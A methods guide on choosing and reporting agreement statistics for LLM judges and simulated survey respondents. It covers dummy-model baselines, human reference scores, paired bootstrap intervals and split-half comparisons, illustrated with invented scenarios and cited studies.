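Each of the four invented models ranks first on at least one statistic, so a researcher who calculates them all can make any model the winner by choosing which statistic to report. Researchers can prevent this by naming the primary statistic in a written plan before scoring any model. The plan should also fix the weights or distance function, the human reference, the treatment of ties and refusals, and the prompt, temperature and number of answers per item. Other statistics can still appear as secondary results.

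The simulation's set-up matters as much as the statistic's formula. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* tried 252 defensible set-ups for simulating 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires. The people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26, while the correlation in the simulated data ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the set-up. The most accurate set-up gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed that to −0.18. Chance errors in a correlation from 85 people rarely exceed 0.2, so chance alone can't explain the range.

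Trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues tested whether 18 models could replace human raters on 20 data sets. With one default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set passed. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, 95 passed. Some of that increase may have come from better prompting methods rather than luck. A researcher who wants to tune the prompt should do it on items separate from those used in the test.

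### Dummy models

Next, the researcher uses only the human labels to score a few dummy models that ignore or reverse the content of the items. If any of them scores nearly as well as a useful model would, the researcher rejects the statistic. Changing the statistic at this stage can't favour a particular model, because the researcher hasn't scored a real one yet.

The table shows the results of this check on the 100 invented scenarios, 20 of which the majority calls "wrong". The scores for the two random dummies are averages over many runs.

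| Dummy | Accuracy | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not wrong" | 0.80 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.76 | undefined |
| Always "wrong" | 0.20 | 0 | −0.66 | −0.54 | undefined |
| Random, 20% "wrong" | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Random, 50% "wrong" | 0.50 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Reverses every majority label | 0 | −0.47 | −0.99 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy and AC1 fail because a constant answer scores about as well as model B, and V fails because the reversed labels get a perfect score. Kappa and alpha pass. The result applies only to this data set. If the majority had labeled half of the scenarios "wrong", a constant answer would score 0.50 on accuracy, which would then pass too.

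*DeepSurvey* (2026), a paper on a system that writes literature reviews, reports a check of this kind for its LLM judge. The judge's kappa with human experts averaged 0.65, compared with 0.70 between experts and almost exactly 0 for a random scorer.

Comparisons of answer distributions need stronger baselines than random guessing. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models with students on multiple-choice tests. One baseline gave the correct option a fixed higher probability and split the rest evenly among the wrong options. Only a few very large models significantly beat it, and only on one set of questions, so most models had learned little about which wrong answers attract students.

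In *Beyond Averages*, no model predicted how much people would buy better than a simple baseline that repeated the overall human distribution for every survey condition. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that models at best tied with simple statistical methods at predicting individuals' answers. These baselines use human answers, so a model that fails to beat them adds little where a survey exists, but it may still be useful where none does.

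Pass-or-fail tests need the same check. Omar and colleagues pass a model if putting it on a panel of three raters increases disagreement by less than 10%. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when alpha among people was above 0.1, but it began to pass below that level. Two of the three pairs of raters include the random labels, so alpha falls by about two thirds. If alpha starts at 0.06, it falls by 0.04, which is less than the permitted loss of 0.09 (10% of the initial disagreement, 1 − 0.06 = 0.94). Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2.

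### The human score

The human score has to come from the same items, the same kind of reference and the same formula as the model's. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026) show the problem that arises when these differ in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*. They used models to label passages as expressing solidarity with migrants, opposition to it, both or neither, and scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. They also scored each human annotator against the consensus of the others.

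| | Main test set | Older debates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with examples in the prompt | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| One person against the others | 0.78 | 0.58 |

GPT-5 scored much lower on the older debates, but people's scores fell even further, so the older passages were probably harder to label. GPT-5 went from scoring slightly below people to scoring level with them.

### Intervals, and the gap between two models

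A different set of 100 scenarios would have given model B a different kappa. An approximate standard error for kappa is

standard error = √(Po × (1 − Po) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − Pe)

The standard error of B's kappa is √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 100) ÷ 0.368, or about 0.10. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of B's kappa, from 0.37 to 0.76. C's kappa of 0.48 is well inside that interval, so 100 scenarios are too few to establish that B is better than C.

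They are enough to separate B from A, whose kappa is 0. Accuracy can't separate the two, because B's lead of 4 percentage points has an interval from about −6 to 14, which includes 0.

James recommends reporting intervals because a p-value for agreement shows only whether it differs from chance, not how precisely the study measured it.

Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between them. The usual method is a *paired bootstrap*:

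1. Draw 100 scenarios at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate kappa for both models on that same draw, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For B and C, the difference is 0.08 and the interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.24. B scores higher in roughly five out of six draws. Drawing separate scenarios for each model would widen the interval to between −0.16 and 0.32, because one model might get an easier set by luck. If the models kept the same error rates, the paired interval would exclude zero with about 400 scenarios.

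Kostikova and colleagues used a paired bootstrap with 10,000 draws. GPT-5 scored highest, but it did not differ significantly from the open model gpt-oss-120B in any of their comparisons.

The choice of paired test matters less than the number of items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four tests to seven pairs of models whose scores were within two percentage points of each other. On six pairs, all four tests found no significant difference. On the seventh, the tests disagreed, with p-values such as 0.049 and 0.054.

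Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating an interval for the difference. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how consistently three examiners and three models graded Thai bar-exam essays. With only 15 sets of scores, alpha was 0.36 among the examiners (interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 among the models (0.54 to 0.91). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.76, excludes zero.

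Overlapping confidence intervals don't establish that a model is equal to a human rater either. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared a model with people as judges of recorded conversations with voice assistants. It treated the model as equal to another human rater on the seven of eight qualities where the intervals overlapped. One of these was the handling of accents, where the correlation between people was only 0.08, so low that a judge that ignored the recordings could have matched it.

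### Why repeated answers are not new items

Suppose B labels each of the 100 scenarios ten times. A researcher who treats the labels as 1,000 separate items would calculate a standard error of 0.03 and an interval from 0.50 to 0.63, which wrongly excludes C's 0.48. The extra labels measure how much B varies on these scenarios, but not how it would do on others.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two sources of error. *Prediction noise* comes from the model's varying answers, and sampling more answers reduces it. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions reduce it.

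The bootstrap should therefore resample whole items, keeping each item's answers together. *CoEval* (2026) does this when an item has several replies, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* resamples questions, each with ten answers. The gender-bias study also warns that a model's repeated answers reflect randomness in one system, so their spread isn't directly comparable with differences between people.

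The human raters are a sample too, so resampling only the items treats the ten people in the invented data as the only ones who matter. Omar and colleagues also resample the human labels within each item, which accounts for some of the uncertainty about who happened to label it.

### Measuring the distance between two halves of the raters

Researchers shouldn't expect a model to have a distance of zero from a small panel, since another panel of the same size wouldn't either. They can estimate how much distance chance alone produces by splitting the human raters into two random halves, measuring the distance between the halves, and averaging over many splits.

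Kostikova and colleagues did this for passages with at least three human labels, using total variation.

| Compared with people's labels | Mean total variation |
|---|---|
| Other people (random halves) | 0.45 |
| Three models combined | 0.49 |
| Single models | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| Model labels shuffled among passages | 0.75 |

The combined models close 87% of the gap between the shuffled labels and the human figure, even though their distance of 0.49 looks poor on a scale from 0 to 1. The single models close 53% to 60% of the gap. Part of the combined models' advantage is automatic, because three votes can be split, unlike a single label.

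The human figure is probably too high. Each passage had only a few raters, so each half contained very few labels and the two halves differed partly by chance. A fairer comparison would measure both the model and one half of the raters against the other half, using as many model answers as there are raters in a half.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) has a similar mismatch. It compares 53 people from the human sample with the rest, and estimates from this that even a perfect model could score only about 0.83 on its measure of survey realism. But each simulated sample had 100 respondents. The smaller sample is noisier, so the true ceiling may be higher.

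With larger samples, the split gives a stricter baseline. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, the Wasserstein distance between random halves of the 85 people averaged 0.05 on one questionnaire, with 95% of splits between 0.02 and 0.09. For the simulated samples, the distance averaged 0.19.

An average can still hide where the distance comes from. If the ten people in the invented data split into two groups of five, the halves differ by 0.23 on average on each contested scenario and by 0 on the unanimous ones. The mean across all scenarios is 0.07, the same as for model F. But F matches people exactly on the contested scenarios, so all of its distance comes from the unanimous ones. Researchers should therefore calculate the baseline separately for contested and unanimous items.

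### Testing whether two distributions are equal

In 2024, Hong and colleagues proposed replacing distances with hypothesis tests. They argue that the choice among distances is arbitrary and that a middling value has no clear meaning without a baseline.

One permutation test starts by assuming that people's and the model's answers to a question come from the same distribution. The researcher pools the answers, repeatedly reassigns them at random to "people" and "model", and counts how often the random groups differ by more than the real ones. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the researcher counts the question as misaligned.

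They applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo on 498 contentious survey questions, prompting the model to answer as a member of various social groups. For every group, at least 75% of the questions counted as misaligned, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

The test provides a baseline, but someone still has to make an arbitrary choice about how to measure the difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues used two measures, one of which assumes that the options have an order.

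The result also depends on the sample size, which is a more serious weakness. The table uses an ordinary chi-squared test on a question with two options.

| People choosing "yes" | Model choosing "yes" | Answers from each | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 100 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 57% | 5,000 | 0.002 |
| 60% | 75% | 20 | 0.31 |

With 5,000 answers, the test rejects a model that is 3 points off, a difference that hardly matters for most purposes, but with 20 answers it fails to reject a model that is 15 points off. A social group with few respondents will therefore tend to look better represented than one with many, even if the model is equally far from both.

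*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own computation, had this problem with more than 11,000 trials. It used an *equivalence test*, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen margin. Instead of choosing a margin, it reported the smallest one the data supported. In the table, that margin would be about 5 points with 5,000 answers and 39 points with 20, so the smaller sample is clearly inconclusive.

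He and colleagues instead base the margin on how much agreement varies among people. This ties the margin to the task, but the researcher still has to choose what fraction of the human variation to allow.

For most studies, the better primary result is the distance between the model and the human sample, reported with an uncertainty interval and alongside the distance between halves of the human sample. A test for equality is still useful for checking whether an apparent gap could be noise.

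### The judge in *EUDAIMONIA*

*EUDAIMONIA* is a good example of how to report agreement for an LLM judge. On the 90 replies that people labelled, Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. They also report raw agreement and the judge's kappa with each person, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.86.

The tables lack intervals. The published figures imply a range of roughly 0.62 to 0.90 for the human kappa, which includes the judge's 0.71.

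A second study used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, and compared three judges.

| | All nine rules | Flattery only |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The overall figure for Claude, the judge used in the benchmark, doesn't show its trouble with flattery. With only 20 replies, the size of that gap is uncertain, but all three judges did much worse than people.

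The ranking of the 26 models is more certain than their violation rates. Replacing Claude with either of the other judges hardly changed the ranking (Spearman correlation of at least 0.96). The violation rates based on Claude's verdicts ranged from 14% to 67%, a spread wide enough that even a judge with a kappa of 0.44 could put most of the models in the right order.

### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

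Huang and colleagues call their kappa of 0.71 "substantial". The term comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who divided kappa into bands and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The upper bands are "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60), "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) and "almost perfect" (above 0.80). *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses these bands for a judge of flattery-driven reasoning, but treats them as a convention rather than a strict rule.

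The bands don't transfer between tasks because kappa depends on more than the quality of the raters. The judge that was right on 90% of both harmful and harmless items had a kappa of 0.80 ("substantial") when half of the items were harmful and 0.14 (below "fair") when 1% were, although its error rates were the same. Model X, which was never more than one step from people on a five-point scale, would be "moderate", "substantial" or "almost perfect" depending only on the weights.

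Some tasks also allow much less agreement than others. Omar and colleagues report alpha for panels in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of three people. On Scruples, a collection of moral judgments about real-life anecdotes, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.45. On the Loneliness data set, it fell from 0.90 to 0.57. Both panels end up with "moderate" agreement, although the model raised agreement on Scruples and greatly reduced it on Loneliness.

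James cites a proposal to replace fixed bands with benchmarks obtained by repeating the labelling. The simplest such benchmark is the human score on the same items, which is more informative than any adjective such as "substantial".

### Publishing the counts and choosing a statistic

The full table of counts lets readers calculate other statistics, weight each kind of error themselves and catch mistakes. For answer distributions, the equivalent is how many people and how many model answers chose each option on each question.

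Publishing the labels for each item is better still. The separate tables for B and C aren't enough to calculate the paired interval, because they don't show that the two models made 12 of their errors on the same scenarios. If the items have to stay private, researchers can publish the labels with anonymous item numbers. They should also list which items they dropped and why.

The table below gives a starting point for each common purpose. Every primary statistic needs an uncertainty interval and, where people do the same task, a human score for comparison.

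| Purpose and data | Primary statistic | Report alongside it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per item, settled answers, equally bad errors | Accuracy against the majority label | Success rate for each label | A constant answer scores well when one label dominates |
| One decision per item, unequal errors | Normalized expected cost | Counts of each kind of error | The ranking depends on the chosen costs |
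| Replacing a human rater, unordered labels | Average alpha between the model and each person | Alpha among people, raw agreement | Falls when one label is rare |
| Replacing a human rater, ordered labels | Average ordinal alpha between the model and each person | Share of exact matches | Depends on the distance function |
| Judge that compares models' violation rates | Balanced accuracy or Youden's J | Phi, prevalence | Unstable with few violations |
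| Judge that picks the best reply to a prompt | Recovery | Share of tied scores | Varies between sets of prompts |
| Label sets with different names | Bias-corrected Cramér's V | V after shuffling the labels | Ignores whether labels match |
| Simulated survey, unordered options | Mean total variation per question | Distance between human halves, score of an even guess | Misses links between questions |
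| Simulated survey, ordered options | Mean Wasserstein distance per question | Distance between human halves, self-correlation distance | Treats all steps as equal |
| Advice on contested questions | Share of people's main views that the reply covers | Accuracy on unanimous items, refusal rates for clear and contested items | Depends on who lists the views |
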